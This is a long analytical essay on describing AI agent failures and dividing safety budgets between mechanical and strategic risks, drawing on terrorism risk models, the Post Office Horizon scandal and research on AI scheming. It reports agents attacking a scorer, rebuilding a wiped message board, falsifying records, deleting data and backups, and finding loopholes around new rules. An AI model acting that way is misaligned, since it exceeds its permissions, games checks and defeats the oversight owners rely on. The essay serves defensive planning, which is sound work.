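In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) defends human-like descriptions because they predict behaviour. He accepts that one could also describe the agents he discusses as programs doing what their training conditioned them to do. But he argues that this description needs a new explanation for each thing they did, including forming a hierarchy of planners and workers, while a comparison with people explains all of it. He notes that people already say a company "wants" something without believing it has a mind.

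Seth's comparison with water captures part of this, because an engineer who blocks one channel has to ask where the water will go next. But water only flows to lower ground that it can reach directly, so it stays in a hollow even if there is a deeper valley over the ridge. The Hugging Face agents spent days researching the scorer, which could help them only much later. An assessor can predict that kind of detour much better by treating the agents as having a goal than by comparing them with water. The assessor can do this without accepting everything that a comparison with humans implies, such as that agents resent being shut down.

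Goedecke also argues that none of this excuses OpenAI. If overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to prove they were mindless before blaming the company. He calls the two points "entirely unrelated", which goes slightly too far, because responsibility depends partly on what could have been foreseen. An owner who knows that a dog digs is more careless for leaving it alone in the garden, and the same applies to a company that knows its agents look for ways round obstacles.

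### When people take the blame for software

The British Post Office's false accusations of theft show how disastrous it can be to infer a goal wrongly, although the accused were people rather than AI systems. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Most branches belonged to self-employed sub-postmasters, whom the Post Office held responsible for any shortfall. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often concluded that they had stolen it. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

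Some of the missing money had never existed. In 2015, Horizon's screen froze while someone at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Each time they pressed "enter" again, Horizon recorded another delivery, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. The High Court ruled in 2019 that Horizon's faults could cause such shortfalls, and Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

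Theft could explain any one shortfall, but it was a much worse explanation for shortfalls among hundreds of people with good records after the Post Office introduced the same software, Horizon, in their branches. Investigators could have tested for theft by comparing Horizon's records with independent ones, but English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters rarely had access to such evidence. The assumption of dishonesty also distorted spending, since the Post Office paid for investigators and lawyers while faults remained in the software.

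The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a related problem in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left a confused crew to fly the plane. Public discussion focused far more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had contributed to them.

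The 2018 Uber crash had a similar aftermath. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not Uber, whose engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the charge had a basis, but a person whose job is to watch a car drive itself for hours is likely to get distracted. Companies can create the same arrangement with AI agents, because if an overloaded reviewer approves a disastrous action, the approval will be on record under the reviewer's name.

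The Post Office insisted that its software was reliable, whereas Khlaaf worries about companies presenting their software as having a will of its own. Either claim can help an organisation avoid blame. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) argues that companies may have an incentive to convince the public that models are agents, because blame can then pass from the company to the model.

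### Too much agency and too little

Suppose an AI agent e-mails a company's salary list to all its staff. Investigators who suspect that the agent wanted to expose unfair pay might spend three weeks testing its values. During that time, every other agent in the company could still open the list and send it out by mistake, even though removing their access would take only ten minutes. PocketOS had a comparable problem. The agent's confession was interesting, but its key would have been just as dangerous if a careless employee had held it.

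OpenAI made the opposite mistake in early July, when it treated the trouble from the agents' message board as an ordinary outage. That would have been reasonable if a script had been filling up a server, but new agents facing the same exercises had the same reasons to communicate. Some of the negligence Khlaaf criticises therefore came from taking the agents' goals too lightly.

An assessor can reduce the risk of both mistakes by establishing what the system had access to before discussing its motives, and then asking what it would probably do if it lost that access.

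### Talking apes and scheming models

People, including researchers, tend to see intentions in anything that behaves a little like a person. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

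The ape research began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but he also recorded the sessions and counted Nim's signs. The recordings showed that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange, and he may have learned only that more signing brought more treats. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

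Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of scheming research, beginning with its reliance on anecdotes. In a well-known story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so the worker would solve a puzzle designed to block bots. Few people who repeat the story mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and used the website on the model's behalf.

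Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack proper controls. In one, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. The researchers presented this as evidence that models can hide their abilities, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. Another study reported that models cheated at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad moves.

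Their third complaint is that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Many experiments give a model conflicting instructions inside a menacing story, such as to complete a task at all costs but also to shut itself down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless setting, by telling a model to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If the model wavers in the same way, then the wavering is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

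Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to exaggerated language. One paper concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them, because the models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to claiming that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can recognise pictures of rooms.

In answering likely objections, they concede that the ape comparison fails in one respect, since AI systems are improving quickly and chimpanzees weren't. They reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence because a catastrophe would be so bad. They are right that the size of a possible loss doesn't make it more likely, but it does affect what an assessor should do. A 2% chance that an agent is scheming may be enough to justify taking away its access to live systems.

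The Center for AI Safety accepted some of the criticism and warned that careless research could make the field look alarmist. It defended words like "thinking" as useful shorthand, because a purely mechanical description can be long or unclear, and noted that researchers can't fully control how others interpret their work. It also thought some of the criticisms gave too little weight to the need to keep up with a fast-moving technology.

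Evidence from 2026 meets some of the objections. The Hugging Face attack didn't depend on a fictional story that invited the agents to behave badly. Anthropic replayed the same run with and without a particular piece of information, the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues asked for. However, the Hugging Face agents had instructions to find the hidden answers and often no honest way to do so, which makes much of their behaviour look more like overzealous instruction-following than a secret plan. The falsified records are the strongest evidence of something closer to scheming, because they were covert and no one had asked for them.

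### Do takeover stories distract from present harms?

Critics often say that talk of an AI takeover draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about either catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated the outcomes' likelihood and impact.

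In two of the experiments, the catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophes. One sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where the headlines reduced the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. The reduction did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

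These results are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about present harms. They are weaker evidence about budgets, because a survey respondent can rate every risk as serious, while a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send each one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, also concludes that the effect on institutions' funding and agendas is still an open question.

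*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds that some don't follow from the ones before. One version holds that talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI, which drew attention away from current harms. But the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investors, that wouldn't mean anyone spent less on reducing present harms.

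Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the stories, so their results don't show whether human-like wording has an effect of its own. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is designed to isolate that effect. The study surveys people before and after they read about an AI system described in either human-like or plain language. Another group reads articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check that a single reading session can change people's views at all. Without that check, finding no difference between the two wordings might mean only that the experiment was too weak to detect one.

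News writers may also describe AI in human-like terms less often than critics assume. News From The States reports that researchers searched a database of more than 20 billion words from news articles in 20 countries and found that writers paired AI with the human-like terms in the study less often than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested.

Experiments on blame give Khlaaf's worry some support. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a human user and an AI system involved in hacking, and the researchers swapped the two roles between groups. When the AI had a medium degree of agency, participants put more blame on whichever of the two had done the hacking. A news story in which agents do the hacking might therefore lead readers to blame the agents. But Khlaaf cares about how blame is split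 between the AI and the company that developed it, and this experiment compared the AI only with its user.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), which examines how mock jurors divide fault, describes two earlier findings that bear more directly on companies. In one study, descriptions of moral violations based on real AI failures led people to attribute more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another, people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more. People may thus be able to blame a machine while still expecting its developer to pay for the harm.

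### Wording an incident report

In September 2026 the Associated Press advised journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* quotes the AP's recommendation to explain instead what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. Naming the builder is a good habit because it keeps the organisation in the story. But an assessor who avoids every word that suggests a goal may fail to mention that the system looks for other routes when blocked, which people need to know when choosing a safeguard.

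A budget committee can learn almost nothing useful from the description "Rogue agents rebuilt their secret society." A longer description, "OpenAI wiped the message board but kept running impossible exercises without adequate monitoring, and new agents built another board to help them pass," shows who made the decisions and what the agents were likely to do next, even if committee members disagree about what goes on inside the agents.

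## How should a budget be split when one risk may respond to defences?

A *strategic risk* is one whose source responds to defences. For example, if an agent takes another route when one is blocked, the money spent on blocking the first is partly wasted. The odds of a *non-strategic risk*, such as a storm or a worn part, do not depend on where the defences are.

This distinction mostly matches the one between goal-directed and mechanical failure. But an agent with only one way to reach its goal can't switch to another when that way is blocked, so for budgeting purposes it is non-strategic. And in the 2003 blackout, the relays that protected some power lines endangered others, even though no agent was choosing a target.

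Much of the research on splitting a budget between risks that respond to defences and risks that don't comes from counter-terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US government had to divide its money between protecting against attackers, who study defences, and protecting against storms.

### Two risks that don't respond

Suppose a large company expects to lose $80 million a year to outages of the AI model it relies on and $20 million a year to faulty scripts. It has $20 million a year to spend on preventing both. If it spends *x* million dollars on a risk, the expected loss from that risk falls to

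*L* × e^(−*kx*)

where *L* is the loss with no spending and *k* measures how well the spending works. With *k* = 0.1 for both risks, each extra $1 million removes about a tenth of whatever loss remains, so later millions save less than earlier ones.

The saving from the next dollar is *k* × *L* × e^(−*kx*), which here is a tenth of the remaining loss. If the next dollar saves more on outages than on scripts, the company gains by moving money from scripts to outages, and it should keep moving money until the savings are equal. Since *k* is the same for both, that happens when the remaining losses are equal:

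1. Let *x* be the spending on outages, so that 20 − *x* goes on scripts. Then 80 × e^(−0.1*x*) = 20 × e^(−0.1(20 − *x*)).
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides: ln 80 − 0.1*x* = ln 20 − 2 + 0.1*x*.
3. Solve for *x*: *x* = (ln 4 + 2) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 16.9.

The company should therefore spend about $16.9 million on outages and $3.1 million on scripts. This leaves $14.7 million of expected loss from each, or $29.4 million in total, compared with $36.8 million if it splits the budget evenly.

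The larger risk shouldn't always get more money. If outages were ten times harder to reduce (*k* = 0.01), the best split would be almost even, at $9.9 million and $10.1 million, although outages would still cause most of the losses. The same calculation shows whether the total budget is large enough. In the original example, one more dollar would prevent about $1.47 of losses, so the company should keep adding money until its budget reaches about $27.7 million.

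### Spreading money against an adversary

When failures happen by chance, defending one area doesn't make them more likely elsewhere, so a defender should try to reduce the average loss. An adversary will look for whatever the defences have left most exposed, so the defender should instead try to reduce the largest loss the adversary could still cause.

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how a defender should divide a budget among several sites when the threat is chance and when it is an adversary. They assumed that each dollar spent on a site does as much good as the last. The best policy against chance was to concentrate money on the sites where it had the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary was to spread it to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matched the common practice of proportional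 allocation.

Suppose a company has $6 million to protect two data centres. A failure in the north would cost $60 million, and each $1 million of protection reduces that loss by $10 million. A failure in the south would cost $45 million, and each $1 million of protection reduces that loss by $5 million. If failures happen by chance and are equally likely at either site, the company should spend everything in the north. That removes the loss there and leaves an average loss of $22.5 million per failure. But a saboteur who knew this would attack the south and do $45 million of damage. If the company spends $3 million at each site, the loss is $30 million wherever the failure happens. Compared with spending everything in the north, this reduces the damage a saboteur can do by $15 million but raises the average loss from a chance failure by $7.5 million.

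The contrast is this sharp partly because of the linear assumption. If returns diminish as in the exponential formula, and if spending works equally well everywhere and chance is equally likely to hit any site, then the same plan is best against both chance and an adversary. It leaves the same remaining loss at every site it defends. With these diminishing returns, the best plans against the two risks differ only to the extent that chance is more likely to hit some sites than others, or that spending works better at some of them.

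### An attacker who does research

Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to assess the danger from a nuclear plant or a spacecraft by estimating the probability of each sequence of failures and the harm it would cause. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended a similar approach to terrorism. They multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and engineered systems.

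Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that terrorism risk is different because terrorists act on what they themselves know and can learn more before they choose. In their main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and Plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can afford to protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

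An ordinary analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, and recommends heavy protection against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work:

- There is a 60% chance that the attacker learns B will work and carries it out.
- There is a 40% chance that the attacker learns B will fail and switches to A, which then has a 30% chance of success.

Heavy protection against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Light protection against both A and B saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The defender therefore does better by protecting against A as well, even though A initially looked like the worse plan to everyone.

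The ordinary answer is sometimes right. If research could only move the chance for B to 40% or 80%, and the chance for A to 25% or 35%, B would remain the better plan whatever the attacker learned, and the defender should protect only against B. Heavy protection against B would also be best if light protection cut deaths to 300,000 instead of 200,000, because light protection would then save only 504,000 lives on average.

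Past data can also lead defenders to focus on the wrong type of attack. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, 46% of past type A attacks succeeded but only 11% of type B attacks did. A's overall rate was higher because elite attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers most of the type B ones. Within each group, B succeeded about twice as often as A. Stronger defences against A would push both groups towards B, and more of their attacks would succeed. An AI company's incident log could mislead in the same way if the company's most capable models had used one route more than the others.

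Ezell replied that his team had already described the method's limitations, that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample disproves a general claim. Their logic is right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the ordinary method gives bad advice, and by their own figures it sometimes gives good advice.

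One recommendation is that, instead of guessing a single probability for each attack, the defender list the probabilities that fit what is known and choose the plan with the smallest expected loss in the worst of those cases. This protects against surprises, but the defender spends part of the budget on this protection even if the worst case was never likely.

### More defence can mean more effort

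An adversary can also respond by trying harder. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, treated the attacker's effort as a quantity that rises or falls with the defences. In one of their examples, the chance of a successful attack is

*a* ÷ (10 × (*a* + *d* + *c*))

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defender's spending and *c* is the security that the target has anyway. The attacker chooses the effort that gives the best return.

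If *c* = 1 and a success is worth 500 to the attacker, in units of effort, then with no defence the attacker's best effort is about 6.1 and the attack succeeds 8.6% of the time. If the defender spends 11.5, the attacker roughly doubles the effort to 12.5, because the target is still worth attacking, and the chance of success falls to 5.0%. A defender who assumed the effort would stay at 6.1 would have expected 3.3%, so the spending achieves only about two-thirds of the expected reduction. Beyond 11.5, further spending reduces the attacker's effort, and at 49 the attacker gives up.

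Zhuang and Bier found that the rule of equal marginal reductions still holds when one risk responds to defences. If a defender spends money on both terrorism and natural disasters, the last dollar spent on each should reduce risk by the same amount. But the defender has to account for the attacker's response when calculating the benefit of counter-terrorism spending.

A strategic risk doesn't automatically deserve more money than a non-strategic one. When there are many targets, an attacker can switch from defended to undefended ones, so strengthening targets one at a time is less worthwhile. Zhuang and Bier concluded that this raises the relative value of protection against natural disasters and of measures that help in any emergency. They thought the US Department of Homeland Security's strong emphasis on terrorism might have been a mistake. They offered these conclusions as qualitative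 insights because the quantities in their model are hard to estimate.

The invented company with three risks faces the same problem once it has paid for a second model supplier. Its next $100,000 would save $100,000 a year if spent on monitoring agents, or $40,000 if spent on checking file paths. But if the agents found another way to do the same damage in more than 60% of the cases that monitoring would otherwise prevent, monitoring would save less than $40,000. The company should then check its file paths first, even though agents that respond to defences are more dangerous.

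### When nobody knows whether the source is strategic

The models so far assume that the defender knows what kind of threat it faces. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, allowed for doubt. If *q* is the probability that the attacker is strategic, the expected loss from one attack is

*q* × (largest remaining loss) + (1 − *q*) × (average remaining loss)

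The remaining loss at a target is its value multiplied by the chance that an attack on it succeeds, and that chance falls exponentially with spending on the target's defence. A strategic attacker chooses the target with the largest remaining loss. A non-strategic attacker chooses targets with fixed probabilities, so the expected loss is the average of the remaining losses, weighted by those probabilities.

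Shan and Zhuang applied this to 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million, the amount the government gave them in 2004 to protect against terrorism. They asked which mistake costs more, treating a non-strategic attacker as strategic or the reverse. In one case, a non-strategic attacker attacks only New York or Chicago, with equal probability. A government planning for that attacker spends about $400 million on New York and the rest on Chicago, and expects to lose $7.5 million. But a strategic attacker would see that San Francisco had no protection and do $57 million of damage there.

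A government that plans for a strategic attacker protects six areas and loses $20.9 million whichever kind of attacker appears. Compared with planning for a non-strategic attacker, it loses $13.4 million more if the attacker is non-strategic and $36.1 million less if the attacker is strategic. On these figures, planning for a strategic attacker is better unless the attacker is at least 73% likely to be non-strategic.

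That was the lowest threshold among Shan and Zhuang's main cases. When they varied the budget between zero and $2 billion, the threshold was always above 58%. They therefore recommended planning for a strategic attacker if the government has no idea which kind it faces. They also noted that the threshold can fall below 50% in extreme cases, and that models like theirs may be hard to apply to problems of realistic size.

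### Two routes to the same database

The same formula can describe a choice about AI agents. Suppose an agent could destroy a company's live database through either its ordinary database account or a forgotten access key, and the loss would cost the company $100,000. The company's engineers have four weeks to make these routes safer. Without any work, either route would always succeed, and each week spent on a route multiplies its chance of success by 1/e, or about 0.37.

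Suppose an agent makes one dangerous attempt. If the attempt is a random mistake, the agent has a 90% chance of using the account and a 10% chance of using the key. If the agent is strategic, it uses whichever route is weaker.

To plan for random mistakes, the engineers apply the equal-reduction rule. The account is nine times as likely to be involved, so it should get ln 9, or about 2.2, more weeks than the key, which means 3.1 weeks on the account and 0.9 on the key. With this split, the expected loss is $8,100 from a random mistake but $40,600 from a strategic agent, which uses the key. If the engineers instead spend two weeks on each route, the expected loss is $13,500 in either case.

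The even plan costs $5,400 more if the attempt is a random mistake and saves $27,100 if it is strategic. If *q* is the probability that the attempt is strategic, the even plan is better on average when 27.1 × *q* is greater than 5.4 × (1 − *q*), which is true when *q* is above 1/6, or about 17%.

The engineers don't have to choose between these two plans. Suppose the probability of strategic behaviour is 10%. As long as the key is the weaker route, the agent uses it in all of the strategic cases and a tenth of the others, which is 19% of cases overall. It uses the account in the remaining 81%. The same rule then gives 2.7 weeks to the account and 1.3 to the key.

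| Plan | Weeks on account and key | Loss if random | Loss if strategic | Average loss if 10% strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For random mistakes | 3.1 and 0.9 | $8,100 | $40,600 | $11,400 |
| Mixed | 2.7 and 1.3 | $8,700 | $27,900 | $10,600 |
| Even | 2 and 2 | $13,500 | $13,500 | $13,500 |

The mixed plan beats the other two because it costs about $600 more in the likely case but saves $12,700 in the unlikely one. As the probability of strategic behaviour rises, the best plan gradually shifts money from the account to the key, becoming even only when that probability reaches 44%. An assessor who only suspects that an agent may respond to defences should therefore move some money to the less used route, but needn't protect both routes equally.

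### Does this apply to AI?

Applying these results to AI is an inference, because the five terrorism papers are about people who intend to do harm and none includes a test of an AI agent.

The formula applies to any source of risk that tends to find the weaker route, whether or not it intends harm. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that reward hacking often means optimising an objective exactly as specified, and an agent doing that may search for the weakest barrier as thoroughly as a saboteur would.

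Some evidence suggests that AI systems adapt to new barriers in this way. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated settings, including pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and added rules to close the loopholes the models found. In five settings, the researchers continued for 100 rounds instead of ten. The models' best scores usually came early, but they kept finding loopholes to the end. In the patent and credit card settings, they adapted to the wording of the new rules while keeping the same underlying exploit. Exploitation continued unless a new rule repaired the reward itself.

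These models had many rounds of training to adapt, whereas an agent that meets a new barrier while working may have only a few attempts. Exploits can also run out. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on training an AI model, describes how the developers had an agent look for exploits in their coding tasks, and the agent found many that their earlier clean-up had missed. They repeated the process until it could find none in any of the tasks. A more capable agent might still find some, but the result suggests that closing routes one at a time can sometimes work.

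One weakness in the comparison with terrorism is that Shan and Zhuang's strategic attacker observes every defence before choosing, while an AI agent may not know which route the engineers strengthened. Suppose the agent can identify the weaker route only half the time, and otherwise uses the account and the key as often as a random mistake would. The even plan then beats the plan for random mistakes only if the probability of strategic behaviour is above 33%. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) examines attackers whose choices are likewise neither random nor perfectly calculated.

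However, Zhuang and Bier found that a defender usually does at least as well by revealing its defences as by hiding them, because an attacker who sees them may decide not to attack. Keeping a monitor secret prevents an agent from planning around it, but it also means the monitor can't deter the agent.

An agent that can try both routes may not need to see the defences. A strategic agent that tries both gets through at least one 43% of the time under the plan for random mistakes and 25% of the time under the even plan. The even plan is still safer against this agent, but by a smaller margin than before, so the threshold rises to 23%. These figures assume that nobody notices the first failed attempt and stops the agent.

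The size of the loss matters even more. The example assumes that the company loses $100,000 either way, but a strategic agent might also delete the backups. If strategic behaviour cost three times as much, the threshold would fall to 1/16, or about 6%. At ten times as much, it would be about 2%.

| Change to the example | Probability of strategic behaviour above which the even plan beats the plan for random mistakes |
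|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Random mistakes use the account 70% of the time instead of 90% | 14% |
| Agent identifies the weaker route only half the time | 33% |
| Agent tries both routes | 23% |
| Strategic behaviour costs three times as much | 6% |

In the original example, two people who put the probability of strategic behaviour at 20% and 60% should both prefer the even plan to the plan for random mistakes. But two people who agree on 10% could choose differently if one expects strategic failures to do three times as much damage. Choosing a plan therefore requires an estimate of the losses as well as expert probabilities.

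Different assumptions about what the money buys can reverse the advice to spread it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) divides a defender's budget between detecting attacks and preventing them. In its formula, spending on detection reduces one part of the risk but increases another, which is larger for more capable attackers. Once the attacker is capable enough, the best amount to spend on detection is zero. That result may be right for the financial system the paper describes, but a company shouldn't cancel its monitoring because of a formula it hasn't checked against its own systems.

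### Adversaries, people and nature

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games to oversee AI. In a security game, a defender commits to a plan and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. American air marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used these games to plan patrols and allocate staff.

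One proposal is to divide a limited number of reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law, where errors differ in how common and how harmful they are. The attacker in such a game could be a person sending malicious requests, someone corrupting the data a model learns from, or nature, meaning the worst failure that might happen. Kim, Choo and colleagues focus on people and institutions and don't attribute agency to the model, so a reader who rejects all talk of AI goals could still use their approach.

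Random checks are an important part of defending against a risk that may respond to defences. Suppose there are two routes, the account and the key, and an inspector can check only one each day. If the inspector always checks the account, a source that learns this can use the key every time. If the inspector tosses a coin each morning to choose, there is an even chance of checking the right route, however well the source knows the method. Unpredictability is much less useful against a mechanical failure, which doesn't adapt to the inspector's timetable.

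But treating nature as an adversary can waste money. In the database example, the even plan increases the expected loss from random mistakes by two-thirds, from $8,100 to $13,500. If the company has good evidence that its failures are random, it gets nothing in return. Kim, Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary in their games is very strong, and suggest studying weaker, more realistic adversaries.

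Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the method that Brown and Cox criticised. They accept that standard failure-rate calculations are insufficient, because an AI system can discover and exploit failures that its designers never thought of. They still have assessors trace how each harm could come about, but ask them to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of giving exact figures. Broad bands reflect uncertainty better than exact guesses, but a band from 1% to 10% spans the 6% threshold in the table, so the assessor would need to work out the best plan at each end.

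A company can narrow that range with a version of the blocked-route test. It could give dummy copies of the two routes equal protection, count how often its agents attempt each, then strengthen the dummy account's protection and count again. If the key's share of attempts rose from 10% to 40%, about a third of the attempts would be responding to the defences. All of that third would go to the key, along with 10% of the other two-thirds, which adds up to 40%. The best plan would then be to spend about 2.2 weeks on the account and 1.8 on the key. The company would need to repeat the experiment whenever it changed models, and it should treat the result as a minimum if its agents might be more cautious when they suspect a test.

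## Which safeguards work against both kinds, and do current rules call for them?

The engineers who were dividing four weeks between a database account and a forgotten access key could more easily delete the key. They could then spend all four weeks on the account, and the expected loss from a dangerous attempt would fall to about $1,800 or less, whether the attempt is a random mistake or strategic. The plans that kept the key left an expected loss of at least $8,100. The engineers don't need to estimate how likely the agent is to behave strategically, because deleting the key helps in either case.

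Other safeguards depend more on the kind of failure.

| Safeguard | Against mechanical failure | Against goal-directed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Strong: a mistake can reach less | Strong if they cover every route |
| Tested backups | Strong for lost data | Strong if the system can't reach them |
| Spending and rate limits | Strong | Useful: they slow the damage |
| Staged release | Strong for common faults | Useful, but may miss rare behaviour |
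| Incident investigation | Strong for faults that recur | Strong if investigators test for a goal |
| Redundancy | Strong if the parts fail independently | Weak if the copies pursue the same thing |
| Averaging repeated attempts | Reduces inconsistent errors only | Weak: leaves a consistent aim unchanged |
| Failure-rate statistics | Useful while the model and its use stay the same | Weak if the system responds to defences |
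| Ordinary testing | Strong for repeatable faults | Weaker if the system behaves differently when it suspects a test |
| Training that changes what a model pursues | Weak | Strong if it works, because it removes the cause |

A capable system may find a way round any single safeguard, so the ratings in the last column are for an organisation that uses several together.

### What each safeguard does

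Engineers use the term *least privilege* for giving a program only the access its current task needs. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list it first among ten principles for managing AI agents. They recommend changing an agent's access as its task changes and requiring explicit approval for any increase. The agent that had to make a software test pass needed only a copy of the customer records. Without access to the live records, it could not have deleted them, either by mistake or on purpose. Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, similarly recommends access keys that expire quickly and strict limits on outgoing connections. The main drawback is inconvenience. Casper and Mindermann quote Huawei's cloud business warning customers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

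Backups work no matter what destroyed the data, as long as an account that can delete the data can't also delete the backups. The agent at PocketOS deleted both the data and the backups at once. A company also needs to practise restoring its backups, since that is the only way to find out whether they work. Backups don't help with harm that restoring data can't reverse, such as a leaked salary list.

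A rate limit gives people time to notice a problem. Suppose a database lets an agent delete at most 100 records an hour. If staff notice the deletions after a day, the company has lost 2,400 of its 40,000 records. Without the limit, it could have lost all 40,000 in seconds. The company has to set the limit high enough for ordinary work, and a task that requires deleting 10,000 records will need somebody's approval.

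Staged release means giving a new system to a few users first. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty update to only 1% of the 8.5 million computers it disabled, it would have disabled about 85,000 and could have stopped there. A small first stage is much worse at revealing rare behaviour. If an agent did something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a first stage of 1,000 tasks would miss it about 90% of the time.

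Investigators can start work on an incident without knowing which kind of failure it was. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents by their effects and include near misses. They studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and dams. They concluded that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

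The next four safeguards in the table are standard engineering and work best when failures are independent and conditions stay the same. Redundancy loses most of its value if the spare parts share even a modest flaw, and a second copy of a model shares nearly all of the first one's flaws. Averaging several answers does not remove consistent errors. Failure-rate statistics go out of date when a developer replaces the model. Ordinary testing is good at finding a wrong file path, because the path is equally wrong in testing and in live use.

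Training can also change what a model pursues. If OpenAI's agents had learned to report an impossible exercise instead of looking for another way to pass, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face. The same training would not have helped with CrowdStrike's faulty update, because the update had no goals to change.

### STPA starts from the dangerous action

After studying the Therac-25 accidents, Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts use it to look for actions that would be dangerous even if every part worked as designed, whereas older methods of hazard analysis usually focus on which part might break.

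The method has four steps. Here is how a company might apply them to an agent with access to its customer database:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is that customer records disappear permanently. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to this loss in bad enough conditions, such as one account having the power to delete both the live records and the backups.
2. **Draw the control structure.** An engineer gives the agent tasks and access, and can take the access away. The agent sends commands to the database. Information comes back from the database to the agent as error messages, and from the agent to the engineer as reports.
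3. **List the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be dangerous.
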